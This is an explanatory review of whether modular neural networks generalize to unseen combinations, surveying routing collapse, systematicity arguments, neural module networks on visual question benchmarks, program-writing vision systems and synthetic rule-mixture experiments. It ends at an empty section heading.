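# Does modularity help neural networks generalize to new combinations and new conditions?

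## What modularity and compositional generalization mean

An artificial neural network is a function built from many simple units and the weighted connections between them. Training adjusts the weights, or parameters, in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. In a monolithic network, all the units and weights are used for every task. A modular network has parts with their own parameters, and it can use, skip or combine these parts depending on the input. Researchers have built modular networks since at least the early 1990s, partly because tasks handled by separate parts should interfere less with one another. A more ambitious goal is generalization, meaning good performance on data that training did not include. A network made of reusable parts might handle a new situation by combining familiar parts in a new way.

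### Modules, routing and specialization

Besides its modules, a modular network needs routing, which determines which modules act on a given input or task, and a way to combine their outputs. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, use this scheme to describe a large and scattered literature in common terms. Sometimes a designer fixes the routing by hand. One example in the paper is dependency parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which) in Guaraní, a South American language that lacks annotated data for the task. One module can learn Guaraní and another can learn parsing, each from data that do exist, and the designer then activates both.

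With learned routing, the network also learns which modules to use for each input. It typically computes a score $p_m$ for each module $m$ and adds up the modules' outputs, weighted by their scores: $\hat{y} = \sum_m p_m \hat{y}_m$. Routing is soft if every module contributes and hard if only a few run. Mixture-of-experts layers, common in large language models, usually run only a few modules per input to save computation.

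*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) studies how learned routing can go wrong, using data that follow known rules. For example, the input might be the pair (1, 2) plus a signal for which rule applies, and the right answer is 3 under addition and 2 under multiplication. With as many modules as rules, perfect specialization means that each module handles exactly one rule. Collapse means that some modules go unused while others handle several rules. In one of the paper's illustrations, module 3 is never used and module 4 handles two rules. The paper measures the worst case of collapse as $1 - R \min_m p(m)$, where $R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is the share of the work that goes to module $m$. The value is 0 when the modules share the work equally and 1 when some module does nothing. A router that spreads the work at random also scores 0 but produces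 no specialization, so an equal share of work doesn't show that a network has divided its task sensibly.

A network can be structurally modular without being functionally modular. Structural modularity describes how densely units connect within groups compared with between groups, while functional modularity describes whether the groups do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested the relationship between the two in a network of two modules, each of which received an image of one handwritten digit. The correct output depended on both digits, but the modules needed to share only about one bit, about whether the digits were odd or even, so the task was well suited to a division of labour. Yet even at a structural modularity above 0.4, where the maximum for this network is 0.5, the modules specialized only weakly.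 Specialization rose sharply only when there were almost no connections between the modules.

Whether modularity is imposed or emergent also matters. In imposed modularity, the designer divides the network into modules and either decides what each module is for, as in the Guaraní case, or leaves that to training. Emergent modularity is a division of function that appears in a network that wasn't designed to have one. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) looks for it under the name "local specialization", in which separate groups of neurons each perform a sub-task that a person could recognize.

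### A hundred tasks or twenty parts

A robot arm that must perform ten actions (push, lift, turn and so on) on ten kinds of object has 100 tasks to learn. A learner can store them as 100 separate skills, in which case practice at pushing a cup doesn't help it push a box. Or it can store 20 reusable parts, one for each action and each kind of object, along with a way to combine them. Adding ten manners, such as slowly or gently, raises the number of tasks to 1,000 but the number of parts to only 30. Real data can have this structure too. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses kitchen videos with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes, which allow 29,100 pairs, though many of those pairs make no sense.

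Compositional generalization is correct performance on combinations that were absent from training, when training did include each of the parts. Many papers call it systematic generalization. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) includes a limit on the size of the training set in its definition. If each task combines $K$ parts out of $M$, the number of tasks grows like $M^K$. By this definition, a model generalizes compositionally if there is a training set that grows more slowly than exponentially in $K$, and any solution optimal on that set is also optimal on the whole family of tasks. A model that needs to see nearly every task does not qualify.

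A held-out task is a fair test only if the training tasks contain everything needed to learn it. Suppose training leaves out only "push the cup", while the arm pushes the other nine objects and performs the other nine actions on the cup. This test is fair, and rather easy, because training covers both pushing and the cup. If training leaves out all ten pushing tasks, failure wouldn't be evidence of poor compositional generalization, because no example showed what pushing is.

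A less obvious problem arises when actions 1–5 are trained only on objects 1–5, and actions 6–10 only on objects 6–10. Every part appears five times and training covers half of the 100 tasks, but the training data may still not determine the right outputs for the other half. Suppose the right output is the sum of one number for the action and one for the object. Raising the numbers for actions 1–5 by 7 and lowering those for objects 1–5 by 7 changes no training output, but it raises the output for action 1 on object 6 by 7. Infinitely many settings therefore fit the training data perfectly but give different outputs for every task that combines an action from one group with an object from the other. Redhardt and colleagues use "compositional support" for the requirement that every part appears in training, and "connected support" for the requirement that no group of parts appears only in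 isolation from the rest.

By contrast, 19 well-chosen tasks are enough to determine the outputs of all 100 in this example: every object with action 1, and every action with object 1. The output for action 4 on object 9 is the output for action 4 on object 1, plus the output for action 1 on object 9, minus the output for action 1 on object 1. But this works only for a learner that already treats outputs as sums of two numbers. A learner that treats the tasks as 100 unrelated facts can't infer the outputs of the other 81. Much of the case for modular networks rests on this difference, and so does much of the difficulty, since somebody or something has to supply the form of the decomposition.

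With larger datasets a tester also has to watch frequencies. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, propose that the parts should occur about equally often in training and testing, while the combinations should differ as much as possible. A learner might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then meet "Who produced Inception?" in the test. They score both requirements with a divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap,

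$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the frequencies of item $k$ in training and in testing. For parts they set $\alpha = 0.5$, which treats the two sides alike, and accept a divergence of at most 0.02. For combinations they set $\alpha = 0.1$, so that the score depends mainly on whether a combination occurred in training at all. An ordinary random split of their question dataset scores 0 for combinations, which means that a high mark on such a split is little evidence of recombination. The splits they built for the purpose score about 0.7.

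### New combinations and other new conditions

Generalizing to unseen combinations is one kind of out-of-distribution generalization, which covers any difference between training and test data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language, lists compositional generalization as one of six kinds of generalization, along with others such as transfer to another language or subject area. Out-of-distribution results therefore don't necessarily show compositional generalization. Mittal and colleagues, for example, test modular networks on input numbers with a wider spread or sequences of a different length, neither of which specifically tests new combinations of familiar parts. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes the clearer approach of testing unseen combinations of image classes separately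 from small amounts of random noise.

There is a good reason to expect modularity to help with one and not the other. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trains networks on targets with two inputs, each of which passes through a function of its own before a third function acts on the sum:

$$y = h\big(g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)\big).$$

A network with one module per input generalized to a region without training data. For a bell-shaped target, each module had learned a quadratic function of its input, which is correct up to constants like those that can shift between actions and objects in the example above. Suppose such a network was trained only on values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. It can combine any $x_1$ and $x_2$ it has seen, even if it has not seen them together, provided that the sum passed to $h$ stays in a range where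 it has learned $h$. But the division into modules does not determine $g_1(5)$, since 5 is outside the training range. Similarly, a module trained on clean images has no obvious advantage on noisy ones just because it is separate from other modules.

### The argument from systematicity

People have long suspected that ordinary networks lack something needed for compositional generalization. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who had learned English by memorizing a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, since it is possible to learn any entry without the rest. But if sentences are built from constituents, and "John", "loves" and "the girl" make the same contribution wherever they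 occur, then anyone who can understand one sentence can also understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic in the same way and so must also have constituents. Connectionist models, as people then called neural networks, seemed to them more like the phrase book, because the architecture allows a network to have a unit for "a stands in relation R to b" without one for "b stands in relation R to a".

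They accepted that a network could behave systematically, since an engineer could follow a policy of adding the second unit whenever the first is present. They objected that this policy would only be stipulated, with no mechanism to enforce it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, press this point with a toy language whose only sentences are aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table handles the language perfectly, and may even be the most efficient way to store it, but it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three.

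Goodale and Mascarenhas are responding to Lake and Baroni (2023), who trained a standard network on a stream of small artificial languages in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* and said they had met the 1988 challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that good behaviour would not be enough to meet it, and that the network's behaviour is not that good anyway. On 100 new strings from Lake and Baroni's test grammar, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 wrong under every assignment. It could also learn words for repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training, but not once or nine times, which is more a failure to go beyond familiar lengths than to recombine.

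Explaining why a network generalizes to new combinations is different from getting it to do so. An experiment can show whether a network gets new combinations right, and an engineer may not need to know more. Modules could also help with the explanation, because they are a natural candidate for the enforcing mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing. If a single module does all the pushing, a fault in that module is unlikely to leave the arm good at pushing boxes but hopeless at pushing cups. That holds only if the module has specialized in pushing and the router selects it whenever the arm has to push.

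### Sparse mechanisms

A more recent argument for modules starts from the structure of the world rather than the mind. On this view, most of what happens in the world comes from separate mechanisms that each affect only a few others, and a network whose modules matched those mechanisms would cope well with change. Mittal and colleagues describe this as a key intuition behind modular systems. New situations would often be new arrangements of old mechanisms, which the network could handle by recombining its modules. Pfeiffer and colleagues draw a second benefit from the same view, which is that when one mechanism changes, only its module needs an update. If the robot's cups become heavier, for example, the arm should have to relearn cups but not pushing.

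It is an open question how far the world is made of parts that can be recombined. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that "kicked the bucket" does not get its meaning from "kicked" and "bucket". Physical actions may have similar exceptions, since pushing a door and pushing a button have little in common as movements. Parts also tend to occur together. Béna and Goodman note that a horse is more likely than a car to have a green background, and in their experiments strong correlation between the two digits prevented specialization. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) makes the optimistic claim that modular networks can learn some controlled tasks from a constant number of examples, however many dimensions the input has. But this claim assumes that the network's division matches the task's structure.

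### Three separate questions

The hope can fail on that condition in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. First, the right decomposition might not help at all. An experimenter can test this by giving the network an oracle decomposition, the true division of the task, and comparing it with a monolithic network. Because the network is given the division, a good result shows that the division helps but leaves open whether any network could find it unaided.

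Whether training finds the division depends on optimization. Boopathy and colleagues found that a monolithic network beat a plain modular one on one task, a sine-wave regression, and they took this as a sign that modular architectures are hard to optimize. Optimization can also be difficult without designed modules. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent, the standard training method, reached compositional solutions only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

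Finally, even if modularity helps a network handle unseen combinations, training won't necessarily favour it, because gradient descent responds to the training loss, which by definition doesn't include those combinations. Training might still favour modularity if it favours simple solutions. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of task families, the number of neurons an ordinary network needs grows only linearly with the number of parts, whereas memorizing every task takes exponential capacity, so the simpler solution might be one that reuses parts. Modular structure could also arise for an unrelated reason and improve generalization as a by-product. In the 2025 work on noise-motivated regularisation, for example, the pressure towards modular wiring comes from a penalty modelled on noise in neurons.

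## Answering visual questions with a given or a learned arrangement of modules

Researchers began testing modular networks on questions about images early on because such questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "What colour is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?". *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) proposed neural module networks, which are assembled for each question from a common set of small networks. Language models have since taken over much of this work, but the experiments of 2015 to 2021 are still useful because researchers controlled how the modules were connected. They could give a network the right decomposition, give it a wrong one, or let it learn one in training.

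### From a question to a network

Take the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?". A ready-made grammatical parser reduces it to a short formula, roughly is(red, above(circle)). Fixed rules then turn the formula into a layout, which specifies which modules to run and how to connect them. The network computes the answer in four steps:

1. The modules attend[red] and attend[circle] each take the image and produce a heatmap, with high values where there are red things or circles.
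2. The module re-attend[above] shifts the heatmap for circles upwards, so that it marks the areas above them.
3. The module combine[and] keeps the places that are high both there and in the heatmap for red.
4. The module measure[is] turns what remains into "yes" or "no".

The attend[red] module starts with untrained weights and learns to find red things from only images, questions and answers. The network uses the same weights for every question that mentions red, and finding red things is the behaviour that helps answer all of them.

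On 244 yes-or-no questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes, the module network got 90.6% right. A monolithic network got 65.3%, hardly better than the 63.0% from always giving the more common answer. When Andreas and colleagues removed the longest questions, which need six modules, from the training set, the module network still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly.

Photographs were harder for the module network. On a large set of questions that people had written about them, it scored 42.7% alone, below the 48.8% of a network that read the question but never saw the image. It reached 54.8% when combined with a question-reading network, about a point above the best monolithic competitor. Some of the trouble came from the parser, which reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), dropping information that any arrangement of modules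 would need to answer the question.

### One partner per object

These results didn't show whether module networks were better at new combinations in particular. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, designed a task to test this. Each image shows five scattered characters from a set of 36 letters and digits, and each question is whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. There are 5,040 possible questions. Both characters are always in the image, along with others placed to mislead a network that attends to only one of them.

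The difficulty depends on how many partners each character has in training. With one partner each, the network might see A compared only with F, in all four relations, and have to compare A with the other 34 characters in the test. In this case, training covers 144 of the 5,040 questions. Every version of the training set has about a million examples, so having fewer partners reduces the variety of questions but not the amount of data.

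Bahdanau and colleagues compared module networks with four generic models, which need no knowledge of the task's structure. Two of these failed to learn the task at any level of difficulty: a plain combination of an image network with a question reader, and a "relation network" that compares all pairs of image positions. The other two learned the task but generalized badly when each character had only one partner in training. FiLM, an image network in which the question rescales the features at each layer, got 34.7% of the unseen questions wrong. MAC, which attends to parts of the question and the image in a series of steps, got 13.7% wrong. Random guessing would get 50% wrong. With all 35 partners in training, both models had error rates below 1%.

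MAC's average doesn't show how much its runs differed. In 3 of 15 runs it got nearly everything right, and in those runs one of its steps had learned to focus on the first character's name and another on the second's. A generic network can therefore learn to divide this task correctly, but with one partner per character MAC usually didn't.

The module networks had three modules, one for each word of the question, and Bahdanau and colleagues connected them in two ways. In the tree layout, the two character modules each process the image, and the relation module takes both their outputs. In the chain layout, the first character's module processes the image, the second character's module processes the first one's output, and the relation module comes last. With only one partner per character in training, tree networks were almost perfect, while chain networks did barely better than guessing.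 Chain networks still failed badly with 18 partners, although they had no difficulty when training included every pair.

The difference comes from what each module receives as input. In a chain, the module for F operates on the output of the module for A. If training never put B before F, the module for F has never received B's output, and training hasn't determined how it will respond. Five chain networks trained on the one-partner version agreed with one another on the unseen questions hardly more than chance would predict. In a tree, the module for F always receives the image, whichever character it is paired with. Only the relation module receives a new pair of inputs, and if these only mark locations, they resemble the inputs it received in training. The tree also helps with characters that never appear second in a training question, which is the case for about 13 of the 36 on average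 when each has one partner. A character's module does the same job in either position, so what it learns in first position carries over to the second.

The chain had the same modules, so modularity alone was not enough. It improved to about the level of FiLM and MAC when Bahdanau and colleagues gave every module direct access to the image.

### Leaving the layout to training

The tree layout was designed by hand. Other researchers had trained networks to predict layouts, but reported needing several thousand correct layouts as examples to start from. Bahdanau and colleagues tested whether a network could at least learn to choose between a tree and a chain. Their network learned a probability for the tree and used it to weight the average of the two layouts' answers. They tried two module designs. In the "Residual" design, the word determines all of a module's weights, while in the "Find"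 design, modules share most weights and the word only rescales their features. The table gives the percentage of errors on unseen pairs.

| Initial probability of the tree | Residual, 1 partner | Find, 1 partner | Residual, 18 partners | Find, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.9 | 47.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With one partner and an initial probability of 0.1 for the tree, training never found the tree. A chain can also fit the training questions, so switching to the tree does little to reduce the training loss. An initial probability of 0.1 is also high, because the number of possible layouts grows exponentially in richer tasks.

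The table's 1.6% error rate for the Residual network that started at 0.5 with one partner is misleading, because the network had not chosen between the tree and the chain. Its probability for the tree ended at 0.56. When the two were tested separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. Their average was still usually right because the tree's answers were mostly correct and the chain's were mostly random.

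In another experiment the layout was a fixed tree, but each module had to learn which words of the question to respond to. Bahdanau and colleagues measured how well the modules divided up the two characters $X$ and $Y$ with

$$\kappa = \min_{w \in \{X,Y\}} \; \max_{k \in \{1,2\}} \; \frac{\alpha_{k,w}}{1-\alpha_{k,R}},$$

where $\alpha_{k,w}$ is the weight that module $k$ gives to word $w$, and $R$ is the relation word. The value is 1 if each character has a module to itself and 0 if both modules respond only to the same one. With one partner per character, the networks made 27.2% errors on average, worse than MAC, and only those with a high $\kappa$ generalized well. With two partners, 9 runs out of 10 were almost perfect, even though many of them had a $\kappa$ of only about 0.6. MAC managed that in 1 run out of 10.

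A little more variety in the data made up for a good deal of missing design, and the modular network needed less variety than the generic one. Mittal and colleagues also found a gap between given and learned divisions in their synthetic rule tasks.

### How finely to divide

Even with the right layout, a designer has to decide how much each module should do. One module could detect all colours, taking the name of the colour as an extra input, or each colour could have its own module. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) gave every network the correct layout and compared using one module for everything, one per group of related sub-tasks (such as all colours), and one per sub-task. They varied this choice separately in the encoder that extracts features from the image, the modules that the layout connects, and the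 classifier that gives the answer.

Their main dataset used handwritten digits that varied in identity, colour, size and lighting, with 21 attributes and 450 combinations, only some of which appeared in training. Networks with one encoder per group did best on new combinations, and those that shared everything did worst. Networks with a module for every sub-task at every stage also did clearly worse than the grouped ones. Some of the gaps were about 15 percentage points. Dividing the encoder helped more than dividing the later stages, although earlier module networks had nearly always used a single encoder. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations didn't raise accuracy in the two tasks where they tried it, so a shortage of data for each small module doesn't explain the result.

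D'Amario and colleagues then tested module networks on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with cubes, cylinders and spheres. In CoGenT, its test of new combinations, the training cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and the training cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test scenes swap these two sets of colours, while spheres can have any colour in both training and testing. A leading module network scored 98.0% on familiar combinations and 73.2% on the swapped ones. With a separate encoder for each group of sub-tasks, it scored 77.3% on the swapped combinations, but its score on the familiar ones fell to 94.4%.

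These networks had an oracle decomposition and still lost 17 to 25 points. The breakdown by question type suggests why. When asked for an object's shape in the swapped scenes, the network with one encoder was right only 40% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three shapes. In training, a red object that isn't a sphere is always a cylinder, so a module for shape can rely partly on colour. The layout assigns "red" and "cube" to separate modules, but the module for "cube" can still use redness as evidence. Separate encoders raised the figure to 52%, presumably because they make it easier to learn shape features that exclude colour.

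It's also hard to say how much better module networks did than generic ones in these studies. D'Amario and colleagues note that module networks can't be compared directly with the generic models FiLM and MAC, because the module networks were given the best layout, while FiLM and MAC had to work out the question's structure themselves.

### Familiar phrases in new places

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) keeps the CLEVR images and changes the questions, whereas CoGenT changes the images. CLEVR includes phrases such as "the cube that is the same size as the brown ball" and questions that join two descriptions with "or", but it never combines them. The seven CLOSURE tests put "same as" phrases where CLEVR allowed only phrases like "left of". For example, one question is how many objects are either cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object.

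All the models had scored at least 97% on CLEVR, but most did much worse on most of the new tests. The module networks with "tensor" modules, which pass a full grid of features from one to the next, failed even with the correct layout. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests for these networks, MAC, and a new "vector" design.

| Where the "same as" phrase appears | Tensor modules, closest CLEVR questions | Tensor modules, correct layout | Vector modules, correct layout | Vector modules, predicted layout | MAC |
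|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a "left of" phrase | 98.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 76.8 |
| In a comparison of two objects | 99.2 | 90.7 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 65.3 |
| After "or" | 94.4 | 44.8 | 91.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 |
| After "and" | 99.0 | 64.9 | 86.3 | 32.5 | 63.7 |

The poor results for tensor modules are a problem for the whole approach, which was meant to let modules be recombined freely. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the modules were passing too much information to one another. A grid of features can carry incidental details about the module that produced it, and the next module may come to depend on them. In the vector design, each module takes the image as a direct input and compresses its output to a single list of numbers by keeping the maximum of each feature over the whole image. With correct layouts, these modules did about as well on six of the seven tests as on familiar questions.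 Neither giving tensor modules direct access to the image nor sharing weights between them achieved this, so the compression seems to matter most. Nobody has explained why very similar tensor modules had generalized perfectly on pairs of characters.

Predicting the layout was the other weak point. The program generator, a standard sequence network trained on all 700,000 CLEVR questions with their correct layouts, often produced wrong layouts on the tests with "and" and "or". On those tests, MAC, which has no explicit layout, did better than vector modules with predicted layouts.

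After further training on 36 questions from each test, with their correct layouts, the vector network did as well on six of the seven tests as it did on familiar questions. Without the layouts, it had to search for them by trial and error. It never sampled the right one for the "and" questions, so its accuracy on them stayed at about 41%. MAC reached 93% on the "and" questions but only about 81% on the comparisons shown in the table. Explicit layouts made the vector network either succeed or fail almost completely on each test, while MAC improved on every test but did not quite reach its accuracy on familiar questions.

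### Language models that write the layout

Large language models made it possible to get layouts without training a predictor. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes two systems from 2023, VisProg and ViperGPT, that use a language model to write a short program that calls ready-made vision models. For "How many black cats are in the image?", ViperGPT might write a program that finds the cats with an object detector, checks whether each is black with another model, and counts the black ones. The program is the layout and the vision models are the modules, but nobody trains them together.

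Decomposing ordinary questions about photographs added little to ViperGPT's performance. ViperGPT did better than BLIP-2, a monolithic model that answers questions about images and is also one of ViperGPT's own modules. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) traced this advantage to the designers' choice of a different set of modules for each benchmark. When ViperGPT used the same full set on every benchmark, its average gain over BLIP-2 fell from 8.7 percentage points to −0.8. A version with BLIP-2 as its only module kept 95% of the full system's performance on questions with open answers and did better than the full system on multiple-choice questions.

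These benchmarks don't isolate new combinations, but the tests in *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) do. In that paper's system, a language model writes a logical formula for each question and trained modules evaluate it. On ReaSCAN, where the task was to find the object that an instruction describes, the system averaged 97.5% over seven kinds of unseen combination, against 85.2% for the better of two transformers (the standard architecture of language models). Almost all of the gain came from new sentence structures. When instructions joined two clauses in an unfamiliar way, the modular system scored 95.9% and the transformer 21.7%. The transformer was slightly ahead on new pairings of attributes, such as a colour with a shape. On CoGenT, the modular system fell from 99.6% to 78.8% and a monolithic one from 99.7% to 76.2%.

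This fits the earlier results. A program can recombine modules to handle new sentences, but recombining them doesn't help a module that learned to recognize cubes partly by their colour.

The program also has to be correct. Kamali and colleagues report that LEFT, the system they built on, solved 92% of a set of CLEVR puzzles with correct programs and 75% with programs from a language model. ViperGPT solved 34% of the same puzzles and VisProg 27%. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), ViperGPT's accuracy on one task fell to almost zero when a weaker language model split the problem into the wrong steps. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that recognizing symbols in the input is no longer the main problem, and that the remaining problem is choosing the symbols and the program. Bahdanau and colleagues had found the same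 weakness in 2018 with three modules and two possible layouts.

Early systems could call only the modules their designers had listed, while some newer ones write their own tools for a given question, according to *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026). In *CodeDance* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code began to use visual operations from one task in others, and to combine them in ways it had not been taught. These are observations of individual solutions, not scores on held-out combinations.

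*AdaReasoner* (2026) tests transfer more directly. It replaces the definitions of all the tools while keeping their functions, and includes a task that was absent from training. A training method aimed at generalization raised the score on that task from 28.09 to 78.91, whereas the basic training recipe was not enough for robust transfer. However, a new task is not quite the same as a new combination of known parts. For any system built on large pretrained models, it is also hard to establish which combinations were already in those models' training data.

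*VisualCoding* (2026) improves on this approach by using labelled examples to refine one program for a family of questions, then running that program on new questions from the family. Averaged over four benchmarks, it beat an agent that chose its tools afresh for each question by 9.33 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 25.14 with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Much of the unreliability of program-writing systems seems to come from working out the decomposition again for each question, and weaker models seem to gain more from reusing a stored one. But each family needs its own labelled examples, so the method doesn't solve the problem of finding a layout for a new kind of question.

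## Perfect, learned and absent specialization on mixtures of known rules

Nobody knows the ideal way to divide work on photographs among modules, so it is hard to tell how far a network falls short of it. Mittal and colleagues avoided this problem by generating data from rules they chose. Because they knew the right division, they could compare networks given that division from the start, networks that had to learn it, and networks with no modules.

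### Four networks for one task

In the simplest version of the task, each example has two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that picks out one of $R$ equally likely rules. The correct output is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2,$$

where each rule has its own fixed pair of coefficients. If rule 1 has the coefficients 2 and −1 and rule 2 has 0.5 and 3, the input (1, 1) should give 1 under rule 1 and 3.5 under rule 2. All the networks receive the label as well as the two numbers, so even a monolithic network has the information it needs. The networks differ in how they use the label.

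| Network | Output | How it chooses modules |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | $\hat{y} = f(x, c)$ | No modules |
| Modular | $\hat{y} = \sum_m p_m(x, c)\, f_m(x, c)$ | Learns to choose from the numbers and the label |
| Label-routed | $\hat{y} = \sum_m p_m(c)\, f_m(x, c)$ | Learns to choose from the label alone |
| Oracle | $\hat{y} = f_c(x, c)$ | Rule $c$ always uses module $c$ |

In the modular network, the weights $p_m$ can depend on $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are unrelated to which rule applies. The label-routed network's weights can't depend on $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it still has to learn which module to use for each rule.

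Given enough units, each network in the table can reproduce any network below it, so a monolithic network, for example, could behave exactly like the oracle. If it does worse, that is probably because training didn't find that solution, although the networks were limited in size and too little capacity may also contribute.

Mittal and colleagues built two more versions of the task for other architectures. One is for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running state. In this version, each step has its own label, and the rule determines how to update the state. The other is for attention, a mechanism that lets each position in a sequence look up information at other positions. In that version, the rule determines which two positions to consult and how to combine their values.

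Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks, with between 2 and 32 rules, five network sizes and the three architectures. Some networks had to predict $y$ itself and others only its sign. For each setting, they used five sets of rules and five random starting points per set. They also kept the total number of parameters roughly equal across the four kinds of network, so with 32 rules each module was much smaller than the monolithic network.

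### The advantage grows with the number of rules

The oracle did best in 61.4% of the comparisons, the label-routed network in 20.5%, the monolithic one in 10.8% and the modular one in 7.3%. But when Mittal and colleagues compared only the last two, the modular network won 59.6% of the time. The order probably reversed because the oracle and the label-routed network do well in much the same settings as the modular network and beat it there. More of the monolithic network's wins come from settings where modules don't help.

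Those are mostly the settings with few rules, where monolithic networks often did about as well as the others and sometimes better. With many rules, the oracle clearly performed best and also learned faster. The modular network generally did better than the monolithic one, but often only by a small margin, so most of the benefit of modules depended on having the right routing.

The label-routed network usually did better than the modular network, so part of the problem is that routers use irrelevant inputs. But it still did much worse than the oracle, even though its router only has to match each label to a different module. With four rules, there are 24 equally good ways to do this, and training often found none of them.

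### Measuring collapse and specialization

Besides worst-case collapse, $1 - R \min_m p(m)$, Mittal and colleagues measured average collapse, which adds up the shortfalls of all modules that do less than their equal share of the work:

$$C_A = \frac{R}{R-1} \sum_m \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{R} - p(m)\right).$$

Neither measure takes into account which rules a module handles. For this they used "inverse mutual information",

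$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R},$$

where $I(m; r)$ is the mutual information between module and rule, or how much one learns about the rule from seeing which module is active. The value is 0 for perfect specialization and 1 if the active module reveals nothing about the rule.

Suppose there are four equally common rules and four modules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles the other two, and module 3 is idle. The modules' shares of the work are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2. Only module 3 falls short of an equal share, so average collapse is $\frac{4}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.33$, while worst-case collapse is 1. Picking out one rule from four takes two bits of information. Half the time the active module is 1 or 2, which identifies the rule and provides both bits. The other half it is module 4, which leaves two candidates and provides one bit. The average is 1.5 bits out of 2,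 so inverse mutual information is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

The table compares this with three other ways to route the same four rules.

| Routing | Average collapse | Worst-case collapse | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One module idle, one with two rules | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| All modules contribute equally to every rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One module does everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

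Two further measures test specialization. "Alignment" is the distance between the network's routing and the nearest one-to-one matching of modules to rules. In the example, one of the four rules would have to move to another module to reach that matching. "Adaptation" changes how often each rule occurs and tests whether the modules' shares of the work change to match. If the four rules made up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data, a perfectly specialized network's modules would have the same shares. In the example, where the two most common rules go to module 4, the shares would be 10%, 20%, 0% and 70%.

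For both learned networks, collapse and specialization got worse as the number of rules grew. The label-routed network collapsed less than the modular one but specialized only slightly better. Worst-case collapse might have risen just because a network with more modules is more likely to leave one idle. With 32 modules, a single idle one brings worst-case collapse to 1 but adds only about 0.03 to average collapse. However, average collapse rose too, so the problem was not confined to one module.

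### How far the results reach

Every training step used newly generated examples, so no network could run short of data. This probably understates the value of the right division, since a main argument for reusable parts is that they reduce the number of examples a learner needs. It may also make learned routers look better than they would with limited data, when they can overfit. Mittal and colleagues note several other simplifications. They didn't tune the training settings for each kind of network, the labels had no noise, the rules were simple, and all the learned routing was soft. The number of modules also always equaled the number of rules, which is unknown in real data.

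The biggest gap for the present question is in the tests on new kinds of data. These tests doubled the variance of the inputs, changed the sequence length from 10 to between 3 and 30, or did both. Their results were often close to those on ordinary test data. Doubling the variance was an especially mild change for networks that predicted only the sign of $y$ in the simplest task. Multiplying both inputs by the same positive number never changes the sign of $\alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$, so the correct boundary between the two classes stays the same.

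No test withheld particular combinations of rules. Each example in the simplest task uses only one rule, so there is nothing to combine. The sequence tasks combine rules, and 32 rules over 10 steps give about $10^{15}$ possible orders. Training included only 128 million sequences, so almost every test sequence had a new order of rules. But the training sequences were sampled at random, and each of the 1,024 possible pairs of neighbouring rules was common among them, so success on this test is weak evidence that the networks can recombine rules.

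### Why routers fail

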